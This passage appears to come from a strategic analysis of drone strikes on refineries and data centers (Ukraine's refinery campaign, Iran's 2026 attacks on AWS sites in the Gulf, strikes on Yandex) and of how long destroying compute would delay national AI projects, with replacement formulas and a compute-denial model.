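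Refining also recovered across the country when the attacks eased. On October 11, President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, and Ukraine attacked Ryazan on October 15, but its strikes slackened for roughly two weeks. By the end of the month, Russian refineries were processing over 700,000 tons (about 5.1 million barrels) a day, close to a normal level and up from 3.6 million barrels a day in July. Ukraine then resumed near-daily strikes, and within four weeks refining had halved.

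An earlier rebound was even faster. Processing fell below 4 million barrels a day after a wave of attacks in late May and was back above 4.5 million in the week beginning June 4.

Vakulenko points out that repeated heating and cooling strains a refinery's equipment and that emergency repairs weaken it, so a plant that restarts after its fifteenth attack is probably in worse condition than before the first. Nobody outside the industry knows how close Ryazan or any other refinery is to a failure that crews cannot fix. If several refineries fail this way at the same time, the damage will last much longer than the attacks.

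### How Russia adapted

Russia could refine about 6.8 million barrels of oil a day but normally refined 5.3 to 5.6 million, so it could lose nearly a fifth of its capacity before it had to process less oil, provided that the undamaged plants were in the right places. This spare capacity helps explain why the attacks of 2025 had such a modest effect, but Ukraine had eliminated it by the summer of 2026.

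Russia exported the crude that its refineries could not process. Its oil exports reached 5.1 million barrels a day in September 2025, the most since May 2023, although export revenue fell to a three-month low, according to UNN's *Drone strikes will hinder Russian oil refineries until mid-2026*. Oil production has fallen only slightly. RANE's *Ukrainian Strikes Deepen Russia's Fuel Refining Crisis* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the IEA expected production to average 8.9 million barrels a day for the year, down from 9.2 million in 2025.

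The Russian government restricted exports of gasoline and jet fuel and let filling stations sell gasoline that met an older, looser standard. Belarus supplied Russia with more than 600,000 tons of gasoline in July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Strikes Push Russian Seaborne Gasoline Imports to a Record 390,000 Tons*. In October and November, Russia imported more diesel than in any similar period since at least 2006, although it had been the world's second-largest diesel exporter before the full-scale invasion.

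These measures worked for a while. Vakulenko notes that by June 19, 2026, only 25 regions had reported supply problems, compared with 57 in early October 2025, although the refineries had lost more output in 2026. By November the reserves were running down. Voloshin (2026) warned in *Hitting diesel* that Russia was using up the stocks it had built during the pause and that diesel could become especially scarce in winter.

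Sanctions slowed the repairs. The European Union banned the sale of refining technology to Russia in 2022. Russian crews can fix simpler equipment fairly quickly, but the more complex equipment needs imported parts, and more of the drones were hitting that equipment in 2026. The strikes and sanctions did more harm together than either would have done alone, because repeated strikes kept refineries in need of scarce parts.

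Air defense stopped most of the drones but failed to protect the refineries. Moscow has some of the heaviest air defenses in Russia, but drones reached a refinery inside the city on June 12, 2026, and again six days later. On the night of the July attack on Ryazan, the regional governor said defenders had shot down 45 drones and falling debris had started fires at industrial sites. The refinery still shut down. If only one FP-1 drone in ten reaches its target, an attacker who can send dozens on one night and dozens more the next month will get some through.

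### Refineries and data centers

Like a refinery, a large AI data center is a fixed site full of expensive equipment that can burn and takes a long time to replace. But a refinery is far more flammable because it holds fuel under heat and pressure. A drone that would start a major fire at the Ryazan refinery might destroy only a few rows of computers in a data center, so the same number of hits may well do less damage.

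When the owners of the Moscow refinery modernized it in 2020, they replaced its many processing units with fewer, larger ones. That made sense in peacetime, but it probably increased the effect of the June attacks. AI developers also choose efficiency over resilience when they keep a training cluster on one site.

Spare capacity is harder to compare. AI companies constantly complain of a chip shortage, so few leading developers probably have a fifth of their compute idle. But most AI compute probably goes to other users, and a government could take over some of it if it cared enough about a damaged project. Russia had no comparable reserve, because the other users of its refineries were its own army, farmers and drivers.

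Refinery parts are often made to order, whereas AI chips of the same model are interchangeable. An American company that lost a building full of chips could order replacements and wait, or pay more to get them sooner. A Chinese company would face US export controls on advanced chips, which could slow its recovery much as sanctions slowed Russia's. Ukraine's campaign suggests that strikes and export controls would reinforce each other.

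Refineries and data centers differ most in how easily their work can be moved. Crude oil has to travel by pipeline, rail or ship to another refinery, and the fuel has to travel back. Vakulenko expected Russia to have trouble getting enough fuel to Moscow by rail even if it could find the fuel elsewhere. Software and data can cross a continent over fiber-optic cable, so an AI company can move an everyday service such as a chatbot to other sites fairly easily if those sites have spare capacity. A leading training run is harder to move because it needs a whole cluster. Attacks on data centers might therefore threaten large training runs more than everyday services, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues would want.

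### The need for an open war

The refinery campaign suggests that a single raid like Spiderweb would not end a rival's AI project. The attacker would have to return, perhaps every month or two, for as long as it wanted the project stopped. It would need a steady supply of drones, fresh intelligence on what the owner had repaired, and a government willing to keep ordering strikes. Such a campaign would be hard to keep below broader hostilities, the top rung of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

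Ukraine could sustain its attacks because it was already fighting for survival and had little to lose by provoking Russia further. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centers in peacetime, the first wave of drones would probably start a war, and any second wave would have to be launched during it.

Even at war, Ukraine faced outside pressure to stop its refinery strikes. In October 2026 the United States threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine if they continued, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that month that Ukraine was resuming the strikes because Russia had refused to observe the truce.

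The campaign also gives some discouraging evidence about deterrence by punishment. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war is more attacks* (2025) argued that Ukraine should answer Russia's strikes on its power sector by hitting the Russian oil industry harder. Ukraine did so, and a year later Russia was stepping up its drone and missile attacks. RANE, a risk analysis company, judged in July 2026 that the fuel crisis was unlikely to make the Kremlin scale down the war in the short term. A government may likewise continue an AI project after losing data centers if it considers the project as vital as the Kremlin considers the war. Strikes may still stop a project that cannot run without its data center, but this is denial rather than punishment, and it lasts only until the repairs are finished.

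Ukraine also benefited from geography, because it borders Russia and can launch drones from its own territory directly into Russian airspace. Omsk is more than 2,500 kilometers away, which is very far for a cheap drone, but the shortest flight from Shanghai to Seattle is about 9,000 kilometers. The United States has bases in Japan and South Korea, within 2,500 kilometers of much of eastern China, while China has no bases that close to the American mainland. The United States could therefore threaten Chinese data centers with such drones more easily than China could threaten American ones, unless China launched them from ships or from inside the United States.

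## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), just across the Gulf from Iran. Less than a day later, another drone struck near an Amazon data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a war.

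The sites belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing power and storage to customers such as banks, governments and software firms. The strikes are much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind than attacks on bombers or refineries are, although there is no sign that anyone was training a leading AI model at these sites.

### The attack and the damage

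The war began on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against neighboring countries, hitting airports, hotels and oil and gas facilities as well as US bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region has three zones. At first AWS said only that "objects" had struck a data center in one of them, "creating sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. By the next day a second zone was also badly impaired.

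Accounts of the timing differ. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise and the damage in Bahrain on the same morning. AWS's own updates, which the outage tracker Pingoru copied, point to a different sequence. They say the first UAE zone lost power at 4:00 a.m. US Pacific time, which was 4:00 p.m. in Dubai. Snowflake's *AWS* (2026), a customer notice from a data company whose service runs on AWS, dates the company's own outage to 4:25 p.m. local time. The first fault in Bahrain came shortly before nine the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Bahrain therefore had well over half a day's warning that data centers were in danger, though the warning was of limited use because a data center cannot be moved.

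The Stack noted that AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. AWS then said that the strikes had caused structural damage and cut the power supply, and that water from fire suppression had done further damage in some places. Local fire departments had also shut off power and generators while they put out the fires.

AWS didn't say how many drones were used, but "directly struck" could mean as little as one hit at each UAE site. RUSI identifies the drones as Shaheds, Iran's long-range one-way attack drones. A Shahed typically carries tens of kilograms of explosive, compared with 1.6 kilograms on each drone in Operation Spiderweb, so the Gulf strikes don't show whether small FPV drones could disable a data center.

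About 60 AWS services went down or became unreliable. Disrupted services across the region included banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, according to Kahn, and The National (2026) reports that government entities also relied on the affected services. Snowflake warned customers in the UAE region that they might be unable to sign in or look up their data. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of only one zone. The service kept working normally after the first zone failed, but its error rates rose when the second did, according to Pingoru's copy of the updates.

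### Six months of recovery

AWS's estimates of the repair time grew from days to months:

| Date in 2026 | AWS's outlook |
|---|---|
| March 2 | At least a day to restore power and connections in Bahrain |
| March 3 | "Prolonged" recovery in both countries |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone |

The two March estimates come from Pingoru's copy of the updates. The April estimate comes from *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB to its customers, and the September estimate from *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Pingoru marks the March incidents as resolved on April 21, but nine days later AWS still predicted months of work, so Pingoru's 50-day figure is not a repair time.

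AWS could fix some problems with software before it repaired the buildings. According to IsDown (2026), another outage tracker, customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files by March 3, but full access to older files depended on physical repairs. AWS urged customers to copy their data out and move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Amazon later said that many customers from the Bahrain region were already running their applications elsewhere.

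In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the military force that carried out the strikes, said it had attacked an Amazon center in Bahrain as part of an operation against seven sites with American or Israeli links, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, and the whole region went offline. The near miss in March was therefore probably not the only cause of the loss of the region.

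On July 21 the Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. BTW Media reported that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini or US authorities had confirmed this, and that AWS's Bahrain region was already out of service. A hit would therefore not have interrupted service, though it might have destroyed equipment that AWS had hoped to save.

In September AWS gave up on recovering data and resources that existed only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* simplifies this to a loss at two facilities, but the damage in Bahrain covered several zones. AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, one of which drones had also struck. It promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early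 2027.

In a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said that most customers had restored backups or copied out the data they could still reach, and were operating from other regions. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in only one place.

Those six months are a poor measure of how long the repairs themselves take. AWS said in March that it had to coordinate with local authorities and make sure its staff could work safely. It also had little reason to rush expensive new equipment into buildings that Iran might hit again. The same damage might take much less time to repair in peacetime, but an attacker who can keep threatening a site may not need to hit it often to keep it out of service.

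### Iran's reasons

The Guard openly claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. Because of that open claim, the case is weak evidence on whether an attacker could deny such strikes. Iran's Fars news agency gave a slightly different reason for the strike in Bahrain, "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

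Iran's accusation has some basis. The Pentagon has a $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Kahn reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions. But there is no public evidence that the Gulf data centers did any of this work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. It is not known whether the strikes affected military computing.

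RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, but considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. It suggests several other motives. The Gulf states had courted American technology companies to depend less on oil, and drones falling on data centers damaged their reputation as a safe place to invest. An attack on a large US technology company might also alarm American stock investors, while failed payments and banking apps would make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gave a similar explanation in The Express Tribune, saying that Iran was trying to make the war more damaging for the United States and the Gulf "to coerce them into ending their operations".

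The strikes were punishment rather than denial, and there is little evidence of how well they worked. A ceasefire followed in April, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, and attacked oil and gas sites. The banking outage was probably a minor factor by comparison.

### The threats after March

Soon after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of the Guard's "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. By mid-March the companies under threat also included Palantir, which makes military software, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026). The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) put the number of US technology companies on Iran's list at 18.

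The Guard carried out at least one of these threats with the April strike in Bahrain, one day after it warned Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

On April 3 the Guard threatened the Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, as Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reported. Stargate UAE is a planned AI campus that would be the largest outside the United States. Of all Iran's threats, this one most resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, because the target is a site for advanced AI. But Iran was using the campus as leverage in a war over other issues, and it did not demand that anyone stop developing a particular AI system.

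Iran renewed its threats in October, when peace talks were stalled. A memorandum it had signed with the United States in June had collapsed within days. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting broke out again, according to the Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

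Later that month, two Iranian security officials said that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea communications cables in the Gulf, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) said the worldwide effect might be small, because less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Ukraine's refinery campaign showed why preventing repairs would matter.

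The October threat meets McCallion's conditions for credibility fairly well. Iran has shown that it can hit data centers in the Gulf and that it is willing to. It also offered assurance by making the threatened strikes conditional on renewed fighting. But if the United States holds back, it will be hard for anyone outside its government to tell how much the risk to Amazon's data centers influenced that decision.

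### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war protects civilian buildings, but a building can lose that protection because of how people use it. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but governments and lawyers widely accept this definition as binding on all states.

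Under this test, a data center that serves only banks and delivery apps is a civilian object. If an army also runs its targeting software in the building, the site becomes "dual-use", and an enemy may be allowed to attack it. It doesn't matter much that Amazon is American or has a contract with the Pentagon.

Even then, the attacker must do what it feasibly can to verify the target beforehand, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI counts outages, lost data and effects on other infrastructure as possible civilian harm, and concludes that military use of the Gulf sites would not necessarily have justified hitting them. Lawyers still disagree about how far lost data counts as damage in this calculation.

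Iran's legal case looks weak. A general complaint that Amazon helps the US military does not establish what a particular building in the UAE was being used for on March 1. The explanation from Fars makes the problem worse, because it says Iran attacked the Bahrain site to learn what it was for. Under the law, an attacker is supposed to find that out before striking.

Finding out is difficult, however, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or of where each one's work runs, and that work can move between sites with little interruption. A building might stop being a military objective within a day without any change visible to a satellite. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, argues that data centers and undersea cables need an international legal framework to protect them. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran whom The New Arab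 interviewed, thinks Gulf states may demand civilian clouds that are completely separate from US military networks. That would make it easier to spare civilian sites, but also to identify military ones.

A peacetime strike on an AI project would face a different legal obstacle, the United Nations Charter's ban on states using force against each other except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. A government that bombed a rival's training cluster would probably have to argue that an unfinished AI model amounted to an imminent attack. Iran never had to make that argument, because the United States and Israel were already bombing the country.

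### Cloud services and AI training

Iran's strikes in March 2026 showed that a few drones can disable an ordinary cloud data center in wartime. They removed some of the doubt that remained after Spiderweb and the refinery campaign about whether a small attack could do more than destroy a few rows of computers. A handful of hits knocked out whole zones, partly through fire, lost power and water damage.

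The attacks did much less damage to Amazon as a company. It planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, and AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter while its Bahrain region was offline. Iran had cut off a small part of Amazon's network, and most of the customers there could move to another part.

A developer that lost its main training cluster would have fewer places to move its work. But the Gulf strikes are not direct evidence of what would happen after such a loss, because AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, before developers began building today's giant AI campuses. No leading developer is known to have lost a training run or postponed a model because of the attacks. The clearest effect on AI so far is that the UAE is reportedly reviewing the design of its planned Stargate site.

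A large AI campus might also survive a few hits better than the AWS sites did because of its size. The original plan for Stargate UAE covered ten square miles. Two or three drones would leave most of a campus that size standing, but a training run that depends on all of its chips at once could still stop until engineers worked around the damage.

Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expected similar attacks outside the Middle East, according to Kahn. However, Iran fits the theory of mutual deterrence poorly because it has no leading AI project that its enemies could have threatened in return.

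## How long a strike would delay an AI project

Six months after Iran's strikes, Amazon had still not restored its Bahrain region, but it was almost certainly adding capacity elsewhere that year far faster than Iran was destroying it. An AI developer could also recover without repairing a damaged data center if its next chips were already on order for another one. The delay therefore depends mainly on what share of its compute an attacker destroys and how fast the developer is adding more.

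At the growth rates of late 2026, a country that lost 90% of its AI compute in one night would replace it in eight or nine months, as long as it could still get chips, money and electricity. The delay would be closer to two and a half years if the attacker kept striking.

### How concentrated the compute is

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would reach roughly 38 million by late November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. If that share still holds, the country has the equivalent of about 29 million H100s.

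By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American sites together have between four and five million, or about a sixth of the national total. No single site has much more than a twentieth of that total. All of these shares are rough, because Epoch AI's map of data centers covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026 (with a range of 30% to 79%).

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This would help a government take control of its country's compute, because it would have only a few companies to deal with. It helps an attacker much less, because each company's chips are in many places.

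China has far less compute, and outsiders know less about it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was about an eighth of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold.

| Source of China's compute | Estimated H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
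| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

More than a third of this compute is outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. Strikes on Chinese territory would miss it, and destroying it would mean attacking a third country. The United States could more easily cut off access to some of it by forbidding cloud companies to rent it out. However, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these distant chips for large training runs.

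Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 3% of ChinaTalk's total. So on the public evidence, neither country has much more than 5% of its compute at one site.

### The arithmetic of replacement

If a country's compute doubles every year, then each year it adds as much compute as it had accumulated in all previous years. If a strike destroyed all of its compute on January 1, the country would have the same amount again a year later, provided the planned deliveries still arrived.

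The same reasoning gives a formula for smaller losses. Let T be the doubling time in months and f the share of compute that the attacker destroys. Without the attack, the country would have 2^(t/T) times its original compute after t months. With the attack, and with every planned addition arriving on schedule, it has that amount minus f. It is back where it started when 2^(t/T) − f = 1, which happens after

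T × log₂(1 + f) months.

If a country's computing capacity was doubling every 12 months before a strike, and it keeps adding capacity as planned, it would replace a 90% loss in about 11 months and a 50% loss in about seven.

A strike delays later goals by less. Suppose a project needs four times the country's present compute, which would normally take 24 months to reach. After a 90% loss, it would take 27.5 months. The delay is only three and a half months because the destroyed chips would have been a small part of the total by then.

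These results change completely if growth depends on the compute that survives, for example because a company buys new chips with the income from its old ones. The country then starts again from 1 − f and grows at the old rate, so it runs behind schedule by

T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

With the same 12-month doubling time, a 50% loss delays the project by a year and a 90% loss delays it by about 40 months. The delay is the same for every later goal, however large.

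The latest measured doubling time is shorter than 12 months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. This figure covers chips sold each quarter, not all chips in use, but total capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, which implies almost the same doubling time. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 implied a doubling time of about seven months, so growth has slowed. It may still be slowing, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

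| Share of compute lost | Doubling time | Time to regain the old capacity | Delay in reaching four times the old capacity | Delay if growth depends on what survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 7.0 months | 2.0 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5.3 months | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 11.1 months | 3.5 months | 40 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 8.3 months | 2.6 months | 30 months |

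Based on the nine-month figure, the United States could replace its largest site, which has about 5% of the country's compute, in less than three weeks, and its five largest sites together in about two months. A developer that lost its main cluster would be much worse off than the country, since it might lose half or more of its own compute. It would have to wait for new chips or get compute from someone else. The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable, but a leading training run needs a large cluster of connected chips.

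The first formula fits a single wave of strikes on American data centers fairly well, because the chips come from factories elsewhere, companies have ordered them far in advance, and many of the buildings that will house them are already under construction at other sites.

The second formula applies if the attacker strikes as often as Ukraine struck Russia's refineries. If the attacker destroys 90% of the existing compute and then 90% of everything the owner adds, the owner always has a tenth of the compute it planned to have, and the delay is 30 months. The formula also applies if the developer has to pay for its own recovery.

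The delay for China is harder to estimate. Its own chip factories might keep working after a strike on its data centers, but they are far behind. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as Chinese firms could supply. If China's compute took 18 months to double rather than nine, every delay in the table's nine-month rows would be twice as long.

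### A model of compute denial

The arithmetic leaves out progress in AI methods, which also determines when a developer can build a given system. A quantitative model from 2026 includes it in estimating how far attacks on compute would set back American and Chinese progress toward superintelligence.

Its basic unit is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a better method trains the same model with half the calculations, each chip provides twice as much effective compute. The analysis sets two targets, the effective compute needed to build an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and the amount needed to build superintelligence.

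The model takes global compute from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean and uses Epoch AI's data to divide it between countries and among sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, an estimate based partly on ChinaTalk's work. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the author expects the United States to restrict imports, smuggling and remote access. The model also follows the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in assuming that more compute leads to better methods by allowing more experiments and more work by AI researchers.

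The author then removed compute from the forecast and measured how much later each country reached the targets. There were three groups of scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50% to 90% of existing compute or the factories that make AI chips | Attacks on data centers cause very little delay. Attacks on factories cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early |
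| Medium | Existing compute and chip factories together | The peak delay is not much longer, but attacks remain effective later in AI development |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

No attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any scenario. The author roughly estimates that attacks of all kinds would cause delays of one to five years.

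Even these delays require several dozen successful attacks on data centers and chip factories, by a conservative count, and one site might need several separate hits. Ukraine's strikes on refineries usually shut them down for only weeks, even in an open war with a neighbor. The attacker in the model must permanently destroy its targets inside a nuclear-armed country. According to the paper, this would be enormously difficult for the United States and nearly impossible for China, which has more sites to hit and weaker forces overseas.

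The model and the simpler arithmetic both lead to the main conclusion that one wave of strikes on data centers would cause little delay. The model's three-year ceiling is also close to the 30 months that the second formula gives for continual attacks. This is partly luck, because the model's maximal scenario includes the loss of chip factories, which lengthens the delay, and faster progress in methods, which shortens it.

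The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and the model combines several forecasts that could each be wrong. The short delays late in development also depend on an intelligence recursion, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the speedup is small, methods will improve more slowly and developers will need more chips to make up for the loss.

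### If construction stops

These results depend most on the assumption that building continues after the attack. The author recognizes that private investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for more data centers once someone had started destroying them. The results therefore apply to a government that will spend whatever it takes to keep to the original schedule.

A pause in installing chips adds to the delay. If a country loses 90% of its capacity, installs no chips for a year, and then resumes its planned additions a year behind schedule, it regains its old capacity after about 20 months instead of eight and reaches every later goal at least a year late.

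In a milder slowdown, companies might keep installing compute at the rate of the month before the attack instead of increasing that rate exponentially. If compute had been doubling every nine months, that rate would be almost 8% of the pre-attack total per month, enough to replace a 90% loss in only about a year.

Private companies might struggle to keep even that up. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that spending on buildings and equipment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies in that position depend on lenders and investors, who can change their minds about funding them within days of an attack.

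A government could pay to replace the destroyed data centers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI clusters in 2026, or 2% of US economic output. That is a huge sum in peacetime, but a country that believed its survival was at stake could afford it. Money would not remove every delay, as Russia found when it had the funds to repair its refineries but still had to wait for imported parts.

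### Pooling the surviving compute

A government could also replace lost compute by taking it from other users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million of the world's 16 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest served other companies and purposes.

Suppose the United States had 12 million of the 16 million and each of the three developers had about 1.3 million. If an attack destroyed half of the national total and the government gave nine-tenths of the rest to one developer, that developer would have 5.4 million, about four times its original amount. By this calculation, the country could lose almost 88% of its compute before the chosen developer had less than it started with.

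In the model, the government responds to a strike by giving the leading developer 90% of the surviving compute and of any compute added later. The developer stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a weaker attack, such as one on chip factories alone, the developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

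Leading developers are used to working on other companies' machines: Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud providers, and Google rents out or uses elsewhere much of the compute that its own AI laboratory might want, as Epoch AI notes. But the surviving chips would be of several kinds and spread over many sites, so they would be easier to use for experiments and for running AI systems as researchers than for one huge training run. The government would also need the legal power to take this compute, and the businesses and public services that relied on it would lose it.

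Pooling compute also works only once, because a government that had given most of its compute to one developer before the attack would have little left to reassign. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralize its resources so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to American ones in training leading models. That would help China compete, but the project would lose almost as large a share of its compute in a later strike as the country did.

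### Attacks on chip supply

An attacker might try to stop new chips from being made rather than destroy existing ones, because chip production is much more concentrated than data centers. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, 92% of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some of these figures rest on research from 2021, and Taiwan's share may have fallen since its main chipmaker, TSMC, began making advanced chips in Arizona.

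In the compute-denial model, destroying a few factories cuts new compute by more than 90% for years. The first replacement formula relies on planned additions, so it fails in this case.

The main drawback of striking chip factories is timing. A dangerous project that needs eight times the compute its country has today cannot go ahead until the factories reopen, but one that needs only 10% more can make up the difference by pooling compute or improving its methods. Governments will probably have little proof that a project is dangerous while it still depends on chips that haven't been made yet. By the time they have proof, most of the chips it needs may already be installed.

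Damage to Taiwan's chip factories would also be hard to confine to a rival, because American and Chinese developers both depend on them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China would lose this supply if it attacked the factories that make the chips. An attack on Taiwan would also mean a war with stakes well beyond AI.

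### What a strike leaves behind

A strike on a data center destroys machines, but most of what a developer has learned does not depend on any particular machine. The weights of even the largest trained model would fit on a few hard drives. If the developer has a copy elsewhere, it can run the model as soon as it finds other suitable chips. It can also use those chips to resume an interrupted training run from the last saved copy, losing only the work done since then.

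The methods also survive in the developer's code, its staff's knowledge and published research. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. One clear difference is that a destroyed warhead is gone, whereas a developer can copy a model before anyone attacks.

Better methods also shorten the recovery. The worst case in the table is a 30-month delay, after a 90% loss with growth that depends on what survives. If new methods kept halving the compute needed for a given model every year after the attack, that delay would fall to about 17 months.

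That may be too optimistic, because finding better methods takes compute too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. As AI systems do more of the research, a developer that loses its chips also loses the use of some of the systems doing that research.

### Whether a short delay could matter

Eight months might be a long time in AI, though it is short in most kinds of military competition. If AI research sped up tenfold, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, eight months would be enough to do almost seven years of research at the ordinary pace.

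The leading countries may also be only months apart. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A strike that set American developers back eight months could in principle erase that lead. But losing eight months of compute would not necessarily delay progress by eight months, and the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese data centers.

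A delay could also give governments time to negotiate or researchers time to make a dangerous system safer, but neither is likely to go well just after an attack. The compute-denial model's author expects the victim to move its project into protected military facilities and to trust its rival even less.

Slowing the leading country in an AI race can itself be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on a verified pause between the United States and China, models two rules that make the leader develop AI more cautiously while its rival keeps racing. Both rules lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up by building its own highly capable system. A strike just before superintelligence could affect the race in the same way, even though it isn't a safety rule.

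## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centers in autumn 2026

Between October 8 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a popular taxi app and a large cloud service. Two of the sites housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. On October 14, drones hit a data center owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI.

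Ukraine's strikes came closer than any earlier attacks to what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the targets included computers that the leading AI developer in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, used for training. But Russian models trail American and Chinese ones. Ukraine said it was responding to a Russian campaign against data centers in Kyiv that had begun a few weeks earlier, and did not say it was trying to stop Russian AI development.

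### Russia's campaign against Kyiv's data centers

In mid-September, Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecom companies, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, summarized in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia had previously damaged Ukrainian cables and phone towers.

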